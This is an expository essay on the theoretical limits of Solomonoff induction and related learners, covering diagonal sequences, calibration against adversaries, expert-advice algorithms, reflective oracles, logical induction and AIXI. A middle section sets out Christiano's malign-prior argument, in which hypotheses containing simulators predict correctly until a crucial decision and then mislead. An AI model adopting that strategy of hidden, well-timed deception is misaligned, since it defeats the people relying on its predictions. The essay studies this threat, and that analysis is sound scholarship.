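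By the diagonal argument, each computable approximation gives some computable sequences probability zero, and these may differ from one approximation to the next. Suppose one approximation consists of Laplace's rule alone, while another also gives some weight to the sequence 101010…. On that sequence, the second approximation's probability for the correct next bit approaches one, while the first's stays close to one half forever. A defender could require all acceptable approximations to give positive probability to the same sequences, but that would assume more about the world than that it is computable.

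An approximation's quality depends on where its errors fall. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies this for predictors that learn by training. In the paper's model, each training sequence comes from an environment drawn at random according to its weight in the mixture, and the predictor is trained to minimise log loss. The mixture itself is the best possible predictor for this task. Let the training gap η be the expected number of bits by which the trained predictor's total loss on a sequence exceeds the mixture's.

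The total squared error of the trained predictor in an environment with weight w, summed over all rounds and both possible bits, is then at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For the universal mixture, w is roughly 2^−K, where K is the complexity of the environment, and the bound is of order K + η·2^K. The first term comes from having to learn which environment one is in. The second comes from imperfect training and grows exponentially with K, even for a gap of one thousandth of a bit.

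| Weight of the environment | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound with η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^−10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2^−20 | 22 | 1,172 |
| 2^−30 | 33 | about 1.2 million |

Li and Teng prove that the exponential term is unavoidable in the worst case. Their argument uses a computable sequence whose opening string has probability q in the mixture. After this opening, a modified predictor gives each of the next N bits of the sequence a probability of one half, and its other predictions are unchanged. In training, the opening appears with probability q and each changed prediction then adds at most one bit of loss, so the gap is at most qN. If q is 2^−20, a gap of 0.001 bits allows 1,048 of these changed predictions. In the environment that produces this sequence, the opening always appears, so the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of only one half in all of those rounds. For infinitely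 many environments, some opening has about the same probability in the mixture as the environment itself, which gives an error of order η·2^K.

However, the average extra squared error, with environments weighted as in training, is at most 0.69η, which is less than a thousandth in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why large language models can score well on broad benchmarks and still do badly in rare situations. An overseer can therefore infer almost nothing from a low average loss about how a model will do in any particular rare environment. Training on the environments that matter helps. If a family of rare tasks makes up one hundredth of the training data, the second term of the bound for that family's average is of order 100η, however rare the family was before.

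Changing the universal machine can also make a predictor's gap much larger. If translating between two machines takes c bits, the gap for a predictor trained on one and tested on the other may be multiplied by up to 4^c, which is about 10^60 for a translator of only 100 bits.

These bounds also assume that η stays finite however long the sequences are. Suwandi's diagonal argument rules this out for any fixed computable predictor, because the predictor's gap from a mixture that includes every computable sequence grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. Li and Teng's guarantees can therefore apply to a real system on sequences of a fixed length, but no program satisfies them on sequences of unlimited length.

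### Is the ideal a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Leike and Hutter take a similar view but require the ideal to be limit-computable, because they consider an ideal useless if no ordinary machine can approximate it. Solomonoff's predictor meets this requirement. Grau-Moya and colleagues have also used the ideal to guide training. In a 2024 project that Li and Teng describe, they trained neural networks on the output of random programs and proposed to come closer to universal prediction by gradually allowing longer programs and running times.

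Sterkenburg concludes from the diagonal arguments that "there can be no universal prediction method". He argues that Solomonoff's predictor could just as well be called unsatisfactory on both universality and computability as the best compromise between them. He also thinks it gives little guidance as an ideal to approximate. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits on program length and running time, so requiring an approximation rules out none of them. Every approximation also loses universal reliability, the one property that made the ideal attractive. He advises researchers to ask instead what assumptions a learning method makes and which data those assumptions suit.

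Sterkenburg's argument is convincing about guarantees. If a developer says that a system approximates Solomonoff induction, an overseer learns nothing about where the system will fail. Defenders of the ideal have a better case when they treat it as a source of methods that can be tested in other ways. The most useful of these methods, mixing predictors, needs nothing uncomputable. Anyone who can list a class of predictors and run them can mix them, and the mixture stays within −log₂ w(i) bits of predictor i on any data, including data chosen to defeat it.

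## Adversaries that respond to the predictions

The diagonal sequences so far have been fixed, and anyone with the predictor's program could compute them in advance. An opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome doesn't need the program, because they can choose the bit with the lower predicted probability. They can therefore also defeat predictors that no program can compute, including Solomonoff's. Something similar happens when spammers rewrite a message until a filter lets it through, or when traders act on a published price forecast.

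### No deterministic forecaster is always calibrated

It takes a long record, rather than one day's weather, to refute forecasts of a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast 70%, and likewise for every other probability they forecast often. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain that calibration lets people act on forecasts without first studying the forecaster's habits. For example, a traveller in a strange city can follow a rule such as "take an umbrella if the forecast is above 70%".

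The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters are certain they will be calibrated. He doubted that any prior could ensure calibration on every possible sequence, and *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none can. In the proof, an opponent reads the forecast probability of rain, x, and sets the true probability to x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and to 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

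Dawid's version of the opponent is deterministic and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. Forecasts below one half are then too low by more than one half, and all other forecasts are too high by at least one half. Belot notes in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every forecaster therefore fails even a very weak test, which only sorts the days into these two groups and compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain in each.

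With 1 for rain, Laplace's rule does as follows against this opponent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

It rains every day that the forecast is slightly below one half and never when it is exactly one half. Over all days, the average forecast and the frequency of rain both approach one half, so the miscalibration only appears when someone groups the days by forecast.

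A single sequence can do this to every computable forecaster. Belot reports a proof by Mark Schervish that there are uncountably many such sequences. None of them is computable, since a forecaster with a computable sequence built in would be right every day.

### Hiding the coin toss

A forecaster can do better by choosing among several forecasts at random. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual model, in which the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. In each round, the forecaster sets the probability of making each possible forecast, the opponent chooses the outcome knowing those probabilities, and then the forecaster draws a forecast.

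In the simplest case, a player makes outright guesses by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the opponent picks, the guess is wrong with probability only one half.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on every sequence, to any desired precision. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a finite game. The number of rounds is fixed, the forecaster may only say 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and the loss measures how far the frequencies of rain are from the forecasts.

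Suppose the opponent has to announce a strategy first, which may be random. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. Over enough rounds, this keeps the expected loss to about 1/k or less. Under John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who announces a strategy first in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain and both may randomize. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected loss just as low when the opponent knows the strategy in advance.

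This proof provides no practical method, because even with ten rounds and eleven permitted forecasts, the forecaster has 11^1023 deterministic strategies to randomize over. But Foster and Hart's 2021 paper contains a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand. Suppose the permitted forecasts run from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. It has rained on 34 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30%, which is four too many, and on 38 of the 100 days with a forecast of 40%, which is two too few. The forecaster now says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. Rain after a 30% forecast would make the record for 30% worse, and rain after a 40% forecast would make the record for 40% better. A dry day would do the opposite. Because 1/3 × 4 = 2/3 × 2, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather.

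If the record for some forecast is exactly right, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise there is a suitable pair of neighbours, because it can't rain too rarely on days with a forecast of 0% or too often on days with a forecast of 100%. In the long run, the expected calibration error is at most half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or five percentage points here. In an earlier method, Dean Foster also chose between two nearby forecasts. He wrote in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) that "the randomization only hides the last digit of the forecast".

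The procedure doesn't try to predict tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only keeps the past record calibrated. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, point out that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test this way, but the forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities. For example, on the sequence 010101…, a forecaster who always says one half is perfectly calibrated.

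### Competing with a set of experts

For a learner that has to guess, the number of errors usually matters more than calibration. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) studies a game in which N experts predict each day whether it will rain, and the learner hears their predictions before making its own. The experts can be people, programs or fixed rules, and the theory assumes nothing about the weather. The learner aims to make not many more errors than the best expert, whichever one that turns out to be.

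A deterministic learner can't achieve this even with two experts, one who always says 1 and one who always says 0. The opponent can use Legg's construction to make the learner wrong in every round, while exactly one of the experts is right. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes 10,000 errors and the better expert makes at most 5,000. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) shows that the natural strategy of following whichever expert has done best so far can fail in almost the same way, because each new leader is wrong in the next round.

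The standard remedy is to follow an expert chosen at random, with better experts more likely. Every expert starts with weight 1. Whenever an expert makes an error, the learner multiplies that expert's weight by e^−η, where η is a small positive number. In each round the learner draws an expert with probability proportional to weight and makes the same guess. If the game lasts T rounds and η = √(8 ln N/T), the learner's expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most

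√((T/2) ln N).

For 10,000 rounds and 16 experts, η is about 0.047, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 4.6%. The bound is then about 118 expected errors more than the best expert makes. If the best expert makes 1,000 errors, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 1,118.

The proof keeps track of the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner errs with probability p in some round, then the experts who are wrong hold a share p of the weight, and the new total is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times the old one. After T rounds with L expected errors, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the best expert's own weight, which is e^(−ηL\*) after L\* errors. Taking logarithms gives

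L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

In the example, each of the two terms is about 59. With a larger η, the learner would find a good expert sooner but would also overreact to errors that were only bad luck.

The bound still holds if the opponent reacts to the learner's past draws, because the learner's probabilities depend only on past outcomes. The actual number of errors also depends on luck, but by a bound in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book, the learner has a 99% probability of making at most about 270 more errors than the best expert.

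No algorithm can do much better in general. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, every learner expects 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, but the luckier of the two constant experts makes about 40 fewer on average. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) proves that with two experts no strategy can guarantee a regret much below √(T/2π), which is about 40 errors when T is 10,000 rounds, and that an algorithm by Thomas Cover comes within a constant of this bound. The learner can do better when some expert is very good. If it knows in advance that the best of 16 experts will make 100 errors, a version by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues keeps the regret to about 19.

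The learner succeeds only relative to the chosen experts. On 010101…, both constant experts are wrong half the time, so the bound allows the learner to be wrong half the time too, however long the pattern lasts. More experts would help, and even a million would raise the bound only from 118 to 263, although the learner would have to run them all. But no set of experts makes a computable learner universal, since even a computable learner that randomizes has a diagonal sequence.

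Regret also takes the outcomes as given. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe it as the change in loss if the learner had always followed one expert "and the environment did not change its action". An opponent who responds to predictions would change its actions. If the learner had followed the expert who always says 1, the opponent would have chosen 0 in every round, and the expert would always have been wrong. Low regret against such an opponent therefore doesn't mean the learner would have done about as well by following the best expert from the start.

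### When the opponent sees the draw

These guarantees all depend on keeping the random draw secret. An opponent who sees which expert the learner has picked can make the learner's prediction wrong in every round, and one who sees the randomly chosen forecast can apply Dawid's rule to it. This is a practical concern because most programs get their random numbers from a deterministic generator, and anyone who knows the generator and its starting value can compute every draw in advance.

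A forecaster can achieve a weaker form of calibration without secrecy. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer developed a method called defensive forecasting, in which the forecaster plays against an imaginary sceptic who bets on the outcomes. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, and then wins S(p) × (outcome − p). The sceptic uses a positive stake to bet on rain and a negative one to bet against it. The stake must vary continuously with p.

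If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster chooses that p and the sceptic wins nothing. Otherwise S is always positive or always negative, because it is continuous. If it is always positive, the forecaster says 1, and the sceptic bets on rain at a price that leaves nothing to win. If it is always negative, the forecaster says 0, and the sceptic bets against rain with the same result. The sceptic therefore never makes money, even if an opponent reads each forecast before choosing the outcome.

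Dawid's rule defeats deterministic forecasters because it responds in opposite ways to forecasts of 0.4999 and 0.5. To profit from this, the sceptic would have to bet on rain at every forecast below 0.5 and against it from 0.5 upwards, so the stake would not be a continuous function of the forecast. If the stake instead falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to −1 at 0.51, the forecaster says 0.5, where the stake is zero.

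*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall* (Foster and Hart, 2015) obtains a similar guarantee by counting nearby forecasts together. It proves that a deterministic forecaster can be calibrated in this smoothed sense even if every forecast is revealed before the outcome is decided. Laplace's rule is calibrated in this sense in the example above, because its forecasts are concentrated near one half and it rains on half of the days.

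Smoothing does little harm if a decision, such as how much stock a shop should order, changes gradually with the forecast. It doesn't help if the decision switches at a sharp threshold. Under Dawid's rule, someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least one half will carry it on exactly the dry days.

### When the errors fall

A regret bound limits how many more errors a learner makes than the best expert, but not when it makes them. With a bound of 118 extra errors in 10,000 rounds, the learner could match the best expert for the first 9,882 rounds and then be wrong in all of the last 118 while that expert is right.

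The bound on a mixture's log loss has the same gap. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 2^−20, a false one has weight 2^−18, and the two make the same good predictions for a million rounds. The ratio of their weights doesn't change, so the false hypothesis still has four times the weight of the true one. If each then gives probability 1 to a different next bit, and no other hypothesis has much weight left, the mixture gives the true bit a probability of only 1/5. The loss on that bit is 2.3 bits, well within the 20 bits that the bound allows, and the false hypothesis's weight then falls to zero. The loss is the same whether the prediction was about a chess move or the safety of a reactor.

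### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some hypotheses in Solomonoff induction might contain agents that exploit this gap on purpose. The universal prior, which sets the hypotheses' starting weights, would then be "malign". Cole Wyeth restates the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* using two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, someone relies on the universal prior to make important decisions. In Adversaria, which a short program can compute, a civilization has evolved that wants to influence those decisions.

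The civilization simulates Predictoria. Each simulation matches the real data until an important decision and then departs from it. One hypothesis in the mixture is that the data come from such a simulation. Its program must describe Adversaria and contain a pointer to the data within that universe. The program for the true hypothesis must describe Predictoria and point to the user's instruments. If the two programs are about equally long, the simulators control a large share of the probability when the decision comes. They could, for example, make actions they dislike appear disastrous.

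Wei Dai argues that the programs could well be about equally long. Both universes might have the same physical laws and differ only in their starting conditions, and the simulations would then arise from the laws and need no further description. The simulators could also abandon each simulation after it had departed from reality and start another from the current state of the real Predictoria. A long record without interference would then not count much against them. Dai also supposes they could run a trillion simulations at once, but Wyeth denies that this would give them a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which roughly cancels the advantage.

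Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's argument. He thought that if the universal prior gives simulators significant weight, then we should too, and it isn't really an attack. He changed his mind "somewhat" because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Under the universal prior, the data might as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data reach a decision maker. The simulators' hypothesis avoids most of these extra bits because the simulators are only interested in decision makers. We know that anyone predicting our universe is part of it, and a prior that doesn't include this knowledge may give simulators too much weight.

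Wyeth thinks the question is now roughly whether describing Adversaria's laws takes more bits than pointing to a decision maker in Predictoria, and he doesn't know the answer. He also lists many obstacles for the simulators. Adversaria has to be simple and still produce intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time could be long. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and have to care about what happens in other universes. If there are several such civilizations, they may need to coordinate, which is hard because none of them can compute the universal prior.

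The simulators also lose influence over time, because a hypothesis that specifies the moment of interference is short only if that moment has a short description. Such moments become rarer, and each one that passes without interference reduces the weight of the simulators' hypotheses. This could still take many years. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

One commenter on the post defends a computable version that mixes only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and points to its bound on total error. Another replies that a hypothesis with goals can stay well within the bound by predicting correctly almost always and choosing when to be wrong. The reply is right about the bound, as the example with two hypotheses shows, but it doesn't establish that hypotheses with goals would have much weight.

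Another suggestion is that an agent with a better decision theory could refuse to respond to simulators, which would remove their reason to interfere. The objection is that the agent would not see a threat it could refuse, because its model of the world would start to predict terrible results for most actions and it has no other beliefs to act on.

The malign-prior argument describes a different problem from diagonalization. A diagonal opponent chooses the real data, and the predictor's loss grows without limit. In Christiano's argument, the real data may follow a simple program and the bound on total loss still holds, but a hypothesis inside the mixture causes a few errors at the worst moments. Solomonoff's predictor isn't vulnerable to diagonalization on computable data because it isn't computable, but that doesn't protect it from such a hypothesis. Adding hypotheses, the usual repair for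 a diagonal sequence, might make this problem worse, since some of the new ones could also predict well until a chosen moment. The diagonal argument is a theorem, while Christiano's depends on guesses about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

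## Environments that contain the learner or other learners

A diagonal sequence can arise even when nobody wants the predictor to fail. If a traffic service forecasts that the bridge will be jammed and the tunnel clear, drivers who trust the forecast take the tunnel to get home, and the forecast turns out wrong. The same thing can happen whenever a learner's environment contains people or programs, possibly learners themselves, that respond to what they expect the learner to do.

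### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two deterministic programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's code. Suppose each could work out what the other will do. If the first chooses heads, the second chooses tails. But the first would predict this and choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses heads. The same happens if we start from tails, so at least one of the programs must fail to predict the other.

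If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, every run contains another run and neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it decides halting only for programs without an oracle, and the opponent now has one.

### A grain of truth

The players might instead learn to predict each other from experience. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move and starts with a prior over the others' strategies, which are rules for choosing the next move, possibly at random, based on the moves so far. Each player also always makes the best response to their current beliefs. If every player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict the game accurately and play close to a Nash equilibrium,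 in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

This condition on the priors is called a grain of truth, and it is realizability applied to opponents. The part of the theorem about learning resembles the earlier bound for mixtures.

The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the strategies that need weight are themselves best responses to priors. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Each strategy in the paper's example class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Against an opponent from this class, the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect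 soon, then defect forever. This response is also in the class, so both players can have a grain of truth.

If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, best responses can fall outside the class. For example, a player might defect once and then try to restore cooperation, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat. No strategy in the class does this, because the original strategies never go back to cooperating and tit-for-tat never defects first.

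In matching pennies, no class of deterministic strategies can contain both players' best responses if the players care only about the current round and each gives every strategy in the class positive prior weight. If a class did contain both, each player would eventually predict the other's every move. The first player would then always match and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible. Adding a missing best response to the class changes the players' beliefs, which produces new best responses.

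### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved more general results of this kind in 1997 and 2005. They apply to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and, if nobody randomizes, a player does better by moving second than by moving first. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

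- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the class also contains a deterministic one that uses only moves the first makes with more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The third condition rules out randomizing as a way to avoid the contradiction in matching pennies, because it requires deterministic versions of the randomizing strategies.

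Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that small uncertainties about payoffs can also prevent learning. In their model, a random amount from a continuous range shifts each player's payoffs slightly. A rational player randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same expected payoff, which has probability zero after the shift. In matching pennies, both players therefore behave deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, each would exploit the other's next move, but they can't both do that. So with probability 1 they don't learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium.

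### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by giving all programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with a fresh draw each time.

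A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then do the opposite by outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then q would be 1, and 1 − q would be 0.
- If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would always have to answer no. Then q would be 0, and 1 − q would be 1.

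The only consistent value is q = 1/2. The program then outputs each bit half the time, and the oracle may answer at random because the probability is exactly at the threshold. As in the games against adversaries, an unpredictable random draw removes the contradiction.

The same reasoning solves matching pennies. Let r be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and s the probability that the second does. The first player asks the oracle, in effect, whether s is above one half, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second asks whether r is above one half, and chooses tails if so. If r were above one half, s would be 0, which would make r equal to 0. If r were below one half, s would be 1, which would make r equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r is one half. The oracle's answers to the first player must then be random, which requires s to be one half as well.

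This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who consult a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. When a game has several equilibria, the shared oracle therefore determines which one the players reach.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all possible questions. At stage k, it looks for answers to the first k questions that remain consistent when the programs involved run for k steps. If it can't extend a set of answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the answers eventually settle.

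It follows that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem in general. If they could, a program could use the oracle to calculate the oracle's answer about that program, instead of asking for the answer directly, and then do the opposite with certainty.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues then consider the class of all environments that a program with a given reflective oracle can generate. When a program stalls, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one bit or the other, so every program defines a proper probability measure. Without the oracle, stalling prevents programs from listing all the computable measures. The class contains a mixture over all its members. It also contains a best response to that mixture, because a player can use the oracle to compare the values of two actions even when they are equal. The class also includes every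 computable environment and environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always chooses heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all. Neither tries anything else, because both assign a high prior probability to earning nothing ever again if they depart from their routine. Agents that explore more can still approach an equilibrium in unknown games.

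Wyeth and colleagues complete the solution for known games. The 2016 paper suggested that its class met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it didn't construct the strategies or prove this. The 2025 paper does both and covers games with more than two actions. Bayesian players whose priors cover the class come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game, even if they don't know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads about half the time.

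Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the class because the class violates the third condition. It contains a diagonal strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what program t would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is program t for some t, so in round t it makes a move that the diagonal strategy never makes. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because the class is countable and doesn't allow payoffs to be shifted by arbitrary real numbers.

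The theorem requires all players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In the work described so far, an agent treats its own strategy as separate from the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Each of its agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

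Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under classical game theory the agent should defect, because it then gets 1 more whatever the copy does. But if the agent expects the copy to make the same choice with probability p, it expects 3p from cooperating and 4 − 3p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above two thirds. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which a choice counts as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists object that the choice has no effect on the copy.

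Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give such agents a grain of truth over a class that includes all computable universes. The agents' prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agents start out expecting some similarity. They converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs need to be accurate only about what actually happens, so an agent may stay wrong about the results of actions it never takes.

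### Facts that take too long to calculate

Without an oracle, a learner that predicts itself or another known program faces a different problem. The answer is already determined, but the learner may not have enough time to calculate it. It then needs to assign probabilities to logical facts, and *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) shows how a time-limited version of Solomonoff's approach can get these probabilities wrong.

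His example uses a function f with values 0 or 1. Calculating f(n) takes 2^n steps, and the values look to any faster program like tosses of a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. A predictor has n² steps to predict bit n of a sequence. Bit 1,000 is f(1000), and bit 7 is 1 if f(7) and f(1000) differ and 0 otherwise. The right probability of a 1 is therefore 1/3 for bit 1,000 and 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 for bit 7.

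By bit 1,000 the predictor has a million steps, and calculating f(7) takes only 128. Suppose f(7) is 0, so that bits 7 and 1,000 must be equal. Nobody can check the earlier guess about bit 7 yet, because that would require f(1000). In this approach, programs toss coins to produce their guesses, and the mixture favours those most likely to get every bit right. If both bits are 1, a program that guesses them independently with the right probabilities succeeds with probability 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27. A program that reuses its guess for bit 7 as its guess for bit 1,000 succeeds with probability 4/9. Copying is also more likely to succeed than guessing independently if both bits are 0.

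The sequence contains a similar pair for every power of ten, so the copying programs come to dominate the mixture. The mixture's probability for bit 1,000 and its successors then switches between 4/9 and 5/9 instead of approaching 1/3. The guess about bit 7 came from ignorance of f(7), so it should not influence the later prediction.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable learner for logical facts. It assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day as a slow theorem prover outputs new theorems. The probabilities serve as market prices for shares in the sentences, and each share pays one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

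A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss, counting as possible every outcome that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appeared. A logical inductor is a learner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day n grows at most as a polynomial in n.

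The algorithm combines a growing list of efficient traders, each with a limited budget. Every day it finds prices at which their combined trades could gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, just as the sceptic's stakes must in defensive forecasting.

The prices must eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit for unlimited profit. If the late digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, the learner's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

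The learner can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own prices. For each day n, consider a sentence that is true exactly when the learner prices it below 80 cents on day n. If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is true and its shares are underpriced, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and its shares are worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and comes so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 cents it is on.

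Each of these sentences is either true or false, and someone with enough time could find out which by calculating the day's price precisely. The learner's probabilities therefore never approach the truth on this sequence, much as a computable predictor never converges on its own diagonal sequence. The logical induction criterion allows this because no efficient trader can exploit the error.

For bits about which the theorem prover reveals nothing, the limiting prices give every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor M gives it. But these limiting prices are only limit-computable, and the prices on a given day may be far from them.

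Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime", and there is no obvious way to direct the algorithm's computation towards a particular question. The criterion also guarantees nothing about the prices on any single day. If someone set every price to zero on day 23 and changed nothing else, the learner would still be a logical inductor.

No program can calculate deadlines for its convergence either. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of one dollar if the sentence is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below one dollar, so it would miss the deadline for some small enough margin. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting for a proof or a missed deadline, but no program can decide this for every sentence. An overseer may therefore know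 that the price of every provable sentence will approach one dollar and have no general way to calculate how long to wait.

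## Agents that must act: exploration, traps and deferring to a mentor

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses, but an agent that chooses actions sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can stay wrong forever about the alternatives. Its actions can also have permanent effects. A robot that drives off a cliff has no later rounds in which to do better, whereas a predictor that guesses badly loses only one round.

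### AIXI

In the usual model, the agent chooses an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the next action after any history. Its value is a weighted average of expected future rewards, where a reward s steps away has weight proportional to γ^s for some discount factor γ below 1. A policy that earns a reward of 0.5 at every step therefore has value 0.5.

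Marcus Hutter combined this model with Solomonoff induction in 2000. His agent, AIXI, uses a universal mixture of the environments that programs can generate, and always takes the action with the highest expected value under that mixture. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is not computable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Realizability also matters more for action than for prediction. A mixture's loss stays close to that of its best hypothesis even if every hypothesis is false, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that one is true.

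Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never giving a reward, 1/4 to its giving one from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to all later starting times. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a plan that tries the second button once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pressing the first, so the agent should explore early on. But if it tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the button will never give a reward becomes 102/103, and it expects to lose more reward than it would gain by trying again. It never does, even if the button starts giving rewards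 at step 101.

### A prior that prevents exploration

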